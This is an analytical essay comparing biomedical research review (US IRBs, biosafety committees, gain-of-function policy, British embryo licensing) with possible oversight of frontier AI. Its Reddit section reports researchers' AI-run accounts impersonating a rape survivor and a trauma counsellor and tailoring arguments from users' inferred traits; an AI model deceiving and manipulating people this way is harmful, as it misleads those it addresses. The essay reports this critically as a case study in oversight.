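# What bioethics review offers, and fails to offer, for oversight of frontier AI

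## What is being compared, and what counts as constraint

Prior review means that someone other than the researcher must examine proposed research before it may begin. Biomedicine has relied on it for about half a century. In the United States, local committees review proposals for experiments on people and for work with engineered DNA. In Britain, a national authority licenses research on human embryos. Additional US rules, which the government rewrote in July 2026, cover experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

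Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them, has no settled equivalent of bioethics review, and people who want one often look to biomedicine for a model. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, chose genetic engineering as one of four precedents largely because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, designed a committee for AI research modeled on those that review engineered DNA. The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We’ve Been Here Before*, warn against relying on a single famous episode and prefer to compare several. That seems right, but the comparison is only informative if we ask the same question of each case, and the useful question is whether the review changed what researchers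 did.

### The four biomedical regimes

An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects. It is a local or commercial committee of at least five people, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Its authority comes from a federal regulation called the Common Rule (*Protection of Human Subjects*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The rule covers studies that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if investigators intervene on or interact with living people or handle identifiable private information about them. A study supported by a department may not start until the institution has certified the IRB's approval. The rule has many exemptions, including most anonymous surveys and food tasting. The Food and Drug Administration's own rules impose a similar requirement on privately funded drug trials.

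Britain put embryo research under a statute, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. LaTourelle explains in *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* that it covers all research on human embryos in the country, and that its fifth section created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to enforce it. Section 3 prohibits anyone from creating, keeping or using an embryo without a licence, apart from narrow exceptions for embryos intended for patients. Under the 14-day rule, which no licence can override, work must end when the primitive streak appears. The streak is the band of cells that first marks out the axis of the body, and the Act treats it as having appeared by the end of 14 days, not counting time in storage.

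Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms, and can then be copied inside a living cell. In the United States, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) at each institution checks the procedures, people and facilities. It applies guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, which enforces them through its funding. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the guidelines cover every such project at an institution that receives NIH support for this kind of work, whoever pays for the project, and an institution that ignores them may lose its awards. More hazardous experiments get more scrutiny. In Jordan's summary, an experiment that would make a microbe resistant to an important drug needs approval from both the committee and the NIH Director, while someone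 engineering rodents at the lowest level of containment need only notify the committee when the work starts. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards, so the guidelines may not last much longer in this form.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed part makes pathogens more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. The legal basis for overseeing it is executive policy. The United States Government (2026) issued the current version on 20 July under an executive order, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice from the health department's preparedness office, confirms that it replaced a 2024 policy. The policy bars federal money for "dangerous" work, which it defines by seven outcomes, such as a wider host range or resistance to treatment,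 together with the possibility of serious harm to society. Work that only might produce such an outcome goes to a committee at the researcher's institution and then to a single federal review body before an agency may fund it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, said the planned start was mid-November. The policy applies to people and institutions that seek or receive federal funds. The government acknowledges in the first footnote that stopping all such research by all US entities would require a new statute.

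### What a frontier AI developer does

An outside reviewer could examine a frontier AI company's work at several points. The company trains a model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips for weeks or months. It uses the model internally, for instance to write code or help build the next model, sometimes well before the public hears of it. It tests the model's abilities and safeguards, and a test can itself do damage if the model has access to real systems. Then it may release the model, either through a service it can switch off or as downloadable files that nobody can recall. A review that starts at release is too late to prevent harm from internal use. Timing is easier for biomedical reviewers, who mostly start from a written proposal for a defined project. The United States Government's 2026 gain-of-function policy leaves purely computational research out of its prohibition,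 even where software designs novel biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. The policy does cover plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory.

### Constraint, bypass and capture

Review *constrains* research when it stops, changes or delays a project, or causes it to move elsewhere, and the project would otherwise have gone ahead as planned. This last condition is the hard one to meet. For example, a committee that demands a clearer consent form does not constrain a team that had already decided to rewrite it.

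*Bypass* is research that escapes review by using another funder, country, legal category or description, or by not being reported. The rules themselves allow some bypasses. The Common Rule does not count public health surveillance or authorised intelligence operations as research, so they need no IRB review. Under the gain-of-function policy, the scientist applying for the grant makes the first written judgement of whether the work is dangerous, and the federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative judgements each year. A bypass need not be dishonest, and it may also be a constraint, as when a team takes a project abroad to avoid a committee at home. Whether the move makes anyone safer depends on the hazard. Moving a drug trial shifts the risk from one group of volunteers to another, whereas a virus that escapes from a foreign laboratory can still reach the country that refused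 the experiment.

The term matters because a narrower one would leave out these cases. Vermeer defines a governance failure as an outcome widely seen as adverse that results from a breach of existing controls. That definition excludes a disaster in a private laboratory that no rule covered.

*Capture* is review that favours the interests of those under review over those of the public it exists to protect. Membership alone does not prove capture. Aidinoff and Kaiser point out that almost everyone at the 1975 Asilomar meeting, whose recommendations shaped the first federal guidelines on recombinant DNA, was a life scientist. That is a good reason to look for capture, but the evidence would have to be something the reviewers approved that a disinterested panel would have refused. A high approval rate is also weak evidence, because applicants who know what a committee wants tend to fix their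 proposals before submitting them.

### Rules that bind and rules that lie dormant

Some rules forbid things that nobody can do yet, or that nobody wants to do. Parliament adopted the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in 1990, but no laboratory came close to growing one for that long until 2016. For those 26 years the limit stopped no experiment that anyone could run, though it may have discouraged some people from trying. Similarly, the American policy of 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms, life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules, as dangerous gain-of-function research, though nobody has yet made one.

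According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, all research that counts as potentially dangerous gain-of-function work under two earlier NIH notices remains paused until the agency sets its own requirements for carrying out the new policy. The pause halts work that already has money and a plan. That looks like constraint in the plain sense, unless a paused project turns out to have continued with another funder.

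Dormant rules may still be worth having, because people agree on a limit more easily before anyone's grant or company depends on crossing it, and the limit may constrain work later. But a dormant rule is no evidence that review can hold back work that capable people badly want to do, as many do in frontier AI.

A rule made a difference only if researchers would have acted differently without it, and nobody records what they would have done. A count of rejections understates constraint because it omits experiments that scientists expected to be refused and so never proposed. A count of amended proposals overstates it because it includes changes that the researchers would have made anyway.

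Even the records that exist are often hard to obtain. The Common Rule requires IRBs to record their votes and their reasons for requiring changes or refusing approval, but it gives federal officials, but not the public, access to those records, and IRBs have to keep them for only three years. Biosafety committees are now easier to study because NIH requires institutions to post online the minutes of every meeting held since June 2025. The most convincing evidence of constraint is a project that a reviewer stopped midway, or a team that could have crossed a limit but did not. Comparisons between countries help a little, though countries with different rules usually also differ in money and talent.

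### What a reviewer can do, and for whom

A reviewer may have the power to see work, advise on it, attach conditions to it or stop it. People often conflate these powers when they call for "oversight".

Seeing means receiving notice or a report without having a say. A university that takes federal life-science money must tell its main funding agency each year about any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that someone else funds. The policy encourages the university to stop such work but does not require it to. The new federal review body for gain-of-function research has a formal role of advising. It has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and then the funding agency decides. The body's power therefore depends on how the agency treats its advice, and ranges from something close to a veto if the agency always follows it to very little if the agency looks for reasons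 to ignore it.

Reviewers probably spend most of their day-to-day work using their power to attach conditions. An IRB can require changes to a study before approving it, and a scientist who wins funding for potentially dangerous pathogen work must follow an agreed plan for limiting the risk.

The power to stop research varies in strength. An IRB can refuse a study, and it can later suspend one that breaks its terms or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. In the faster procedure for low-risk studies, a single reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject it. The HFEA has a stronger power, because work without its licence is illegal. A funding agency can stop only its own funding, so a scientist with another backer can carry on, subject to whatever other law applies.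 No body can stop an experiment that it never hears about. Jordan lists the power to stop research among the open design questions for an AI committee.

Reviewers also differ in whom or what they protect. IRBs protect research subjects, who can hear about the risks and decline to take part, which is why so much of the Common Rule concerns consent. Under the rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board can therefore correctly approve a study that is harmless to its participants even if applying its findings could endanger other people.

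The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function rules protect the public, laboratory workers and the environment. Reviewers can't get consent from a whole population, so they must weigh risk against benefit on its behalf and scrutinize containment. In embryo research, people disagree about the embryo's moral status, including whether a ten-day embryo can be wronged, and no laboratory result will settle this. A limit set at a fixed day of development lets them agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it.

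Oversight of frontier AI would most obviously protect the public and the people who use the models. The contested moral status of the systems may also matter. Jordan would give committee seats to people who "speak for the systems", much as vets speak for laboratory animals.

Of the four biomedical regimes, only the British one binds everyone in the country regardless of who pays.

| Regime | Strongest power over a project | Object of protection | Reach |
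|---|---|---|---|
| Human-subjects research (US) | Stop: the IRB can refuse or suspend | The research subject | Research that a federal department conducts, funds or regulates |
| Embryo research (UK) | Stop: the work is illegal without an HFEA licence | The embryo's contested moral status | Everyone |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | Stop: the riskier experiments need IBC approval first | The public, laboratory workers and the environment | Grantees only, but including their privately funded projects |
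| Gain-of-function research (US) | Advise: the review body recommends and the agency can withhold the money | The public | Grantees and applicants for federal funds |

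## Local committee review: institutional review boards and biosafety committees

The American system of local ethics committees grew out of the Tuskegee syphilis study, which reviewers had examined and allowed to continue. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began studying hundreds of African American men around Tuskegee, Alabama, some with syphilis and some without, to record the course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943. The researchers did not offer it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. In 1969, federal health officials had asked a panel of doctors whether to end the study, and nearly all of them favoured continuing.

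Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required any institution that wanted health-department money for biomedical or behavioural research on people to set up an IRB to review it. The Act also created a national commission, whose 1979 Belmont Report gave boards their principles: respect for persons, which in practice mostly means informed consent; beneficence, which means keeping risks low and worth taking; and justice, which means not concentrating the risks on the people who are easiest to recruit. The health department and other agencies adopted the Common Rule in 1991. Their 2017 revision exempted more kinds of study and dropped periodic re-review for many low-risk ones.

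### One protocol, from submission to suspension

Suppose a psychologist at an American university has a federal grant to test whether a chatbot relieves depression in 200 adults. Her university has already promised the government in writing that it will follow the Common Rule. She submits a protocol (the written plan of the study) and her consent form. Under federal guidance, someone else who knows the regulations well should then decide how much review the study needs.

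The rule exempts eight categories of study, according to the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. One is "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks that adults agree to beforehand, such as playing an online game or solving puzzles against background noise. If the psychologist only wanted healthy volunteers to solve puzzles with a chatbot's help, and recorded their answers anonymously, the board would probably never discuss her study.

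Expedited review is for types of study that are on a government list and pose no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. The chair or one experienced member reads the protocol alone. But some of this psychologist's patients may be suicidal, so her protocol goes to the full board. A majority of the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour.

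Board members must determine that the study avoids unnecessary risk to participants, and that the remaining risk is reasonable given the likely benefit to them and the importance of what the study may find. Recruitment must be fair. Participants must give informed consent, and the psychologist must protect their privacy and, where appropriate, monitor the incoming data for signs of harm. If some participants are vulnerable to pressure, the study must include additional safeguards. A sensible board would also ask her how the study will respond if a participant types at two in the morning that he wants to die.

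If the board refuses the study, it must give written reasons and let her reply. Once the board approves it, she can begin, but she needs the board's approval before changing the procedure, unless the change removes an immediate hazard. The board reviews the study at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains, and it may send someone to watch her obtain consent. The university must promptly tell the board and federal officials about unexpected problems that put people at risk, and the board may then suspend the study. If other American universities join the trial, one board normally reviews it for all of them, as has been required since January 2020.

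### Harms the board should leave aside

The criterion on risks and benefits, section 46.111(a)(2) of the regulation, instructs boards to leave aside the long-range effects of a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. There is a decent reason for this restriction. Without it, a board could refuse a study of needle exchanges or school vouchers because its members disliked what a legislature might do with the findings.

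Under this restriction, the board counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but ignores the harm that other people might do with it. In the chatbot trial, the board would weigh the danger to the 200 participants, but it should not weigh the possibility that a company might use the results to build a more manipulative product for millions of teenagers. The criterion also covers only risks to *subjects*, so it excludes even immediate danger to bystanders. Most of the harms that people fear from frontier AI fall under one of these two exclusions. Someone might use a model to attack a computer network or design a pathogen, or a model under test might damage a stranger's system.

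Much AI research would not reach this criterion. A team that trains a model on text from the public web has no contact with the people who wrote it, and the rule exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is already public.

Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, maintain that the United States is the only country that bars ethics committees from considering downstream consequences. They still oppose lifting this restriction because, in their view, IRBs are already short of money and training and are badly placed to foresee what a discovery will lead to. Consent offers little protection, because someone who refuses to join a study can still suffer if other members of a group she belongs to take part and the findings harm that group. *Governing AI-driven health research* (2021) is more optimistic about IRBs and recommends ways to adapt them to health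 research that uses AI. Even a well-adapted IRB would still have to find the expertise to forecast harm to people outside the study, which is different from the expertise needed to review a consent form.

### Biosafety committees look outward

An institutional biosafety committee first considers the risks an experiment poses to people nearby, including whether an engineered microbe could infect a technician or escape from the building. It also considers which of four containment levels the work needs. NIH's guidelines require the committee to have at least five members, including two who have no tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community.

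Biosafety committees judge hazards to outsiders, which is closer to what an AI reviewer would have to do, but their guidelines are mainly about accidents during the work. The guidelines don't require a committee that is satisfied with a laboratory's airflow and training to ask what a stranger could do with the published method. The government deals with that risk through its separate policy on gain-of-function research. An American scientist can therefore satisfy both kinds of local committee without either considering how someone might misuse the results.

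Evidence on how well biosafety committees work is thin, and much of it comes from the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons. In 2004 it asked committees across the United States for their minutes. Many could not or would not produce useful ones, and some had rarely or never met. In 2007 the group's requests for records revealed that Texas A&M University had not reported a laboratory worker's 2006 infection with *Brucella*, a dangerous bacterium. Federal officials then suspended the university's work on the most dangerous pathogens. The group was looking for failures, and its survey did not randomly sample committee decisions. A laboratory can also be safe even if its committee keeps bad minutes. But the committees that never met were not reviewing anything, and nobody in government had noticed. Institutions must now post their minutes online, which should make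 a less partisan study possible.

### How boards decide

There is no national count of how often IRBs refuse a study. Boards that register with the health department report roughly how many protocols they reviewed, but not how many they refused or changed. Boards also negotiate, and a researcher who meets every objection gets approval.

Sending many boards the same protocol is a better way to see how they behave. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes a study that had to do this because each of its 43 Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sites required its own approval. One site exempted the study, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one refused it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them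 insisted. The team spent about 4,680 staff hours on the approvals over 19 months.

The protocol was essentially the same everywhere, so most of the variation must have come from the boards. This was a low-risk observational study, and boards might agree more about a dangerous drug. Still, the experience fits a wider pattern. *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) describes one board exempting a study while another gives a very similar one full review. The paper attributes this partly to boards often having no searchable record of their past decisions. It proposes training language models on those decisions to check new applications for consistency, while people still decide whether to approve them.

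Requiring a single board to review a multi-site study prevents disagreement between boards and, in theory, saves time, but it doesn't ensure that the board's decision is right. The requirement has also been awkward in practice. Molly Klote, who worked at the VA before she ran the federal office that oversees IRBs, told Defino (2025), in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*, that the VA had to grant multiple waivers. Some of its university partners had computer systems that did not meet federal security rules, so the VA could not send them data. Klote also said that nobody had collected data on whether the requirement worked.

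### Boards for hire

Much of the review is no longer done locally. Commercial boards, which GAO calls independent IRBs, charge for their reviews and have no affiliation with the institution doing the research. They have existed since 1968. In April 2021 they made up only 2% of the 2,303 boards that GAO counted as active, but that year they reviewed 48% of the research on investigational drugs in the federal data, up from 25% in 2012. University boards reviewed 42%. These figures may exaggerate the shift because the pandemic had shut down much university research, but a later assessment by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also put the commercial share at about half. The industry has also consolidated, partly with private-equity money. GAO estimated that of the 31 organisations listed in the 2021 registry as running commercial boards, 19 were still doing so when it checked.

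Sponsors like commercial boards because they are quick. Two of them told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, while two boards based at research institutions reported about 18 weeks. The sample is small, but there are plausible reasons for the difference. Commercial boards can pay their members and often meet at least weekly, whereas university boards depend on volunteers with other jobs. University boards may also try to improve a study's scientific design, which takes longer and annoys some researchers.

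A company that depends on fees may avoid displeasing the clients who pay them. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) argued that private-equity ownership had made these conflicts of interest worse. AI auditors paid by the developers they examine raise the same concern.

The best-known evidence comes from an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009. Its investigators invented a medical device, a gel for surgeons to pour into a patient's abdomen, and asked three commercial boards to approve a protocol for testing it on people. One approved it. After the test became public, that board agreed to take on no new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed. GAO also registered a nonexistent IRB with the federal office, where officials said they had no staff to verify registrations and did not think checking was worthwhile.

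The fake device test exposed one very bad board and a government that had not noticed it. People often cite the test as proof that payment corrupts review, but the other two boards also relied on fees, and they rejected the protocol. Still, one very bad board is enough to weaken oversight when sponsors are free to choose which board reviews their protocol.

### Who inspects the boards

Two agencies inspect IRBs. The FDA covers research on the products it regulates, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the health department, covers research that the department supports. Many boards answer to both. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared the two agencies' records over twelve years.

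| Fiscal years 2010 to 2021 | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | 133 | 7 |
| Studies examined in each inspection | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
| Inspections that found serious violations (FDA) or any rule-breaking by the board (OHRP) | 4% | 42% |
| Boards or institutions restricted as a result | 8 | 0 |

The agencies use different thresholds, so the 4% and the 42% are not directly comparable. Allegations don't seem to explain OHRP's higher figure. They prompted two thirds of its inspections, but the figure for its 29 routine inspections was even higher, at 52%. A more likely explanation is that OHRP inspects more thoroughly, reading many more studies and sitting in on a board meeting. The FDA's most common findings were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. At OHRP's rate of inspection, an average board would wait more than a century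 for a visit.

Neither agency has measured whether IRBs protect people. The health department's inspector general recommended in 1998 that officials work out how to do so, and other bodies have repeated the advice since. A board's contribution is hard to measure because it is one safeguard among several and is hard to separate from that of a careful investigator. After the 2023 report, officials consulted an advisory committee and held public meetings on possible measures. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, but noted that the department had not adopted any new approach.

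OHRP has since become weaker. Klote became its director in early 2025, and the administration dismissed her six months later, in July, as part of its cuts to the federal workforce. She did not oppose its aims, and told Defino, "I want to deregulate." She had also planned the one serious attempt to find out which parts of the system work. She had arranged for the VA to pay for a coordinator who would test some of the Common Rule's requirements by experiment, possibly in randomised trials, and an NIH official had agreed to fund routine audits of NIH grantees. The work stopped for lack of staff, because the NIH official retired and the coordinator's post still needed signatures when Klote left.

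The office's caseload shows the decline. OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*, a set of quarterly figures from its compliance division, records 11 open cases at the end of fiscal 2024 and 2 a year later. Meanwhile, complaints about research on people rose from 63 in fiscal 2024 to 128 in fiscal 2025. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 the office received 47 more and had 3 open cases, none of them routine. It is hard to see these figures as a sign of healthy oversight, but they may overstate the fall in activity, because the office can settle a complaint without opening a case and generally does not publish those efforts.

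A single serious investigation can also take up most of such an office's effort. In 2021 OHRP learned that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. According to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, OHRP investigators found problems across the institute, including in how its ethics board reviewed proposals. The head of compliance at the time estimated that the case took 60 to 70% of her division's effort. In 2023, after the local board had failed, the federal office suspended federally supported research on people at the institute.

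OHRP still exists, and its *April/May Newsletter* (2026) announced a shorter version of the form in which institutions promise to follow the rules. The Common Rule may also change. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a hostile account in a political newsletter, reported in September that the health department had given notice of a deregulatory revision, including a new definition of undue influence on vulnerable subjects. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a related effort to speed up clinical trials, in which the department's inspector general asked for views on loosening the limits on what sponsors may give participants.

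### Does review cost more lives than it saves?

Some critics think the system should never have grown this large. Carl Schneider, a law professor, argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that IRBs do more harm than good and that better-run boards would not fix the problem. Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist, makes a similar complaint in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) but wants to repair the system. In a 2011 article, they proposed a way to estimate how many lives are lost because of the system.

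Suppose a trial is going to show that a treatment works, and doctors will then adopt it. Every month that review adds to the trial delays the benefit by a month. The number of deaths this causes is the number of patients who would have received the treatment in that month, multiplied by the share it would have saved. To take an invented example, if 10,000 people a month have the condition and the treatment saves one in a hundred, a month's delay leads to 100 deaths. Few trials endanger that many of their own participants. Yet a board has a strong incentive to ignore the deaths caused by delay, because nobody can identify those patients, while a participant who dies in a trial is known and has a family who may sue.

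Critics also have a good real example. In the mid-2000s more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, tried a checklist of simple precautions, such as handwashing, for inserting tubes into large veins. Bloodstream infections fell by up to two thirds. The IRB at Johns Hopkins University, whose researchers ran the project, had sensibly judged it exempt. OHRP, a federal office, overruled the board in 2007, and the hospitals stopped collecting data until the office relented early the next year, after a public outcry.

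The arithmetic gives large numbers only for studies that find something lifesaving that doctors then adopt quickly, and most studies don't lead to that. It also counts the whole review period as delay, although a team may spend those weeks on contracts and hiring it would have had to do anyway. And it leaves out reckless trials that nobody proposed because a board would have refused them. Even so, it is a strong argument for letting harmless studies through quickly, though a much weaker one for letting a company test a new drug on people with no outside check.

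Defenders have no equivalent calculation and rely on trust and on cases. *The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)* (2025), a joint statement by four research-ethics organisations (AEREO, PRIM&R, AAHRPP and CARE-Q) issued shortly before Klote's dismissal, called the office vital to protecting research participants and urged the administration to restore it. The psychiatric institute is the sort of case defenders have in mind, though it provides evidence both for and against local boards.

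A trial called SUPPORT, which ran at 22 American sites from 2004 to 2009, randomly assigned premature babies to the lower or higher part of the accepted range of oxygen levels. Fewer babies in the lower group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013, the federal Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the consent forms approved by the lead site's IRB had not described these foreseeable risks. Prominent researchers and ethicists objected that both oxygen levels were standard care. The office put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on what counts as a foreseeable risk, and a decade later the guidance was still unfinished. The trial changed how doctors treat premature babies and probably saved lives. But the babies' parents may have had a real grievance about what they weren't told, and consent is the part of the job that IRBs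 are supposed to be best at.

So far, the drawbacks of IRB review are better documented than its benefits. Waeiss and colleagues, who want more ethical scrutiny of research, concede that there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects participants.

### Facebook and Reddit: the edge of jurisdiction

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them, showing some people fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, reported that people who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly more negatively, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. The effect was tiny, but the study caused considerable public anger.

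The Common Rule did not apply to the experiment because Facebook was a private company spending its own money. Yet the experiment looks like the kind of research IRBs exist to review, since the Code of Federal Regulations counts changing a person's surroundings for research purposes as an "intervention". Jeffrey Hancock worked at Cornell University, which had an IRB, but Cornell decided that no review was necessary because he had seen only the results and had no access to individual users' data. A university scientist could therefore help design an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people and publish it in a leading journal without a board's approval. The authors treated agreement to Facebook's data policy as consent, although the company added "research" to the policy's list of uses only months after the experiment.

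The research escaped review because it fell outside the legal category that requires it, and nobody had to hide anything. A frontier AI company that tests a more flattering or persuasive model on a random share of its users, without federal funding, is in much the same position. After the scandal, Facebook set up an internal review process, which it designed and staffed itself.

A committee reviewed the second case. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used a model to guess users' age, sex and politics from their posting history and tailor its arguments accordingly. The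 forum's rules required disclosure of AI-written comments, but the moderators and users learned of the experiment only after it ended.

A faculty ethics committee reviewed the project before it began. The university said the committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and respect the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the team also switched to personalised arguments partway through without consulting the committee again. The Common Rule would have required new approval for that change. After the moderators went public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish. The university also promised stricter review.

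The reviewers at Zurich spotted the main problems but could not require changes. Cornell's board had that power, but the study fell outside its remit. In both cases, the pressure that changed anyone's behaviour came later, from users and journalists, much as it had at Tuskegee.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University left its IRB unchanged and created the Ethics and Society Review to cover harms that IRBs leave aside. The review began in 2020 with proposals for grants from the university's AI institute. Applicants write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, beyond its own participants, and how they will reduce them. Faculty from several disciplines read the statement and may ask for a better plan or a conversation. The institute releases the money only when the process is complete. Waeiss and colleagues, some of whom helped create the scheme,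 describe it as coaching. A typical concern is that a medical AI system might inherit biases that worsen unequal access to care, which would harm patients who never took part in the research.

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) covers the panel's first year, when it handled 41 proposals. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. This is better evidence of changed research than most IRBs can offer. But the people who ran the scheme also evaluated it, there was no comparison group, and the respondents had an interest in staying on good terms with a funder. The design changes may also have been small. The survey could not show that they prevented any harm, and the projects were too new to tell.

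The arrangement works because Stanford's reviewers reach researchers before the funding is released, while the plan can still change. By contrast, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began asking authors to discuss the social consequences of their work when they submitted papers, after the research was done. The European Research Council, which funds research across Europe, goes further than Stanford in ethically complex projects and writes the promised precautions into the grant contract.

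Waeiss and colleagues worry most about scaling the scheme. Carefully reading hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a great deal of unpaid faculty time and delays grants, and they fear that a larger version would become a perfunctory checklist. The scheme also depends on researchers needing the grant money. A Stanford professor who finds another sponsor can skip the review, and a frontier developer that pays for its own training runs never applies for a grant.

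## Licensing with a fixed limit: embryo research in Britain

A researcher can avoid Stanford's review by using private money, but a British scientist who wants to grow a human embryo needs a licence whoever is paying. Under licensing, the work is a crime until a public authority permits it. Committee approval is usually weaker, since an American scientist who ignores her IRB puts federal money at risk but does not normally commit a crime. Registration is weaker still, because the registrant only has to tell an authority what she is doing before she carries on, and the authority may not check.

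British licensing began as a voluntary scheme. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on growing embryos. Parliament took six years to legislate. To provide oversight in the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. It inspected clinics and approved research within Warnock's limit, but it had no legal power over anyone who refused to take part.

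Scientists had good reason to cooperate, because a strict limit that left room for research looked much better than a ban. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, and the bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available for debate. Parliament eventually passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which according to LaTourelle was the world's first comprehensive national policy on human embryos.

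### What a licence permits

The 1990 Act sets two tests for a research project. The activity must be "necessary or desirable" for a purpose on a statutory list, and the use of human embryos must be necessary for the research. The second test is stricter. A scientist who could answer her question with mouse embryos or cultured cells should not get a licence, even if the question is worthwhile.

The original list had five purposes: treating infertility, understanding congenital disease, understanding miscarriage, improving contraception, and detecting genetic abnormalities before an embryo implants. Ministers could add others by regulation, and did so in 2001 to let scientists derive stem cells for research on serious disease. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* replaced the list with eight main purposes. One of them is increasing knowledge about how embryos develop, which must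 cover almost any competent experiment in basic embryology. The Act kept the requirement that embryos be necessary for the research, and licensing decisions now depend more on it.

Each licence covers one project at a specified site, under one named supervisor, for up to three years. The HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022) let the authority's staff enter the site at any reasonable time, examine the records and watch the work. The laboratory must label every embryo individually. It may not start a new licensable activity until the HFEA has amended the licence, and may not use embryos donated for one project in another. Donors can withdraw consent until the scientists use the embryo, and must be able to discuss the research with someone outside their treatment team.

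Section 41 of the Act sets the criminal penalties. Working on an embryo without a licence carries up to two years in prison, as does knowingly or recklessly giving false information to get one. The maximum is ten years for acts that no licence can authorise, including keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit. A licensed scientist who lets an embryo grow too long can therefore face a heavier sentence than someone who works on a three-day embryo without a licence. People charged under the Act can defend themselves by showing that they held a licence and took all reasonable steps to avoid the offence.

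### One application, from request to result

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the HFEA for permission to edit the genes of human embryos. It was the first such request in Britain, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *HFEA decides in favour of genetic editing application*. She wanted to disable particular genes to find out which ones a healthy embryo needs in its first week. According to the law firm Penningtons (2016), the Crick had held an embryo research licence since 2005. The current one was due to expire in March 2016, and Niakan applied to renew it on new terms.

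A first-time applicant would have started with an enquiry form. The HFEA then assigns an inspector who advises on the requirements, according to *Human fertilisation and embryology licence*, the government's guide for applicants. The HFEA's *General Direction 0008* (2024) says the authority will not normally consider an application that is incomplete or comes without the fee. Outside scientists review the research proposal, and inspectors report on the laboratory.

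Niakan's application went to a licence committee on 14 January 2016. HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016) list four members, including the chair, geneticist Andy Greenfield, and his deputy, Bishop Lee Rayfield. A lawyer advised them. A research ethics committee had not yet approved the gene editing. The Act does not require ethics approval before a licence, as the health minister George Freeman told Parliament in an answer published in UKPOL's *Robert Flello* (2016), but the HFEA expected it in its own guidance. Imperial College London's *HFEA License Applications* (2024) instructs scientists there to obtain ethics approval before they apply.

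The lawyer advised the committee that it could adjourn or add a condition, and it chose to add one. The HFEA announced that Niakan could have her licence but could not edit any genes until the project had ethics approval. It also published the minutes and the inspection report, whereas outsiders can rarely see an American IRB's reasoning. In 2017 Niakan's team reported that embryos in which they had disabled the gene *OCT4* mostly failed to form a normal blastocyst, the ball of roughly 200 cells that an embryo becomes by the end of its first week.

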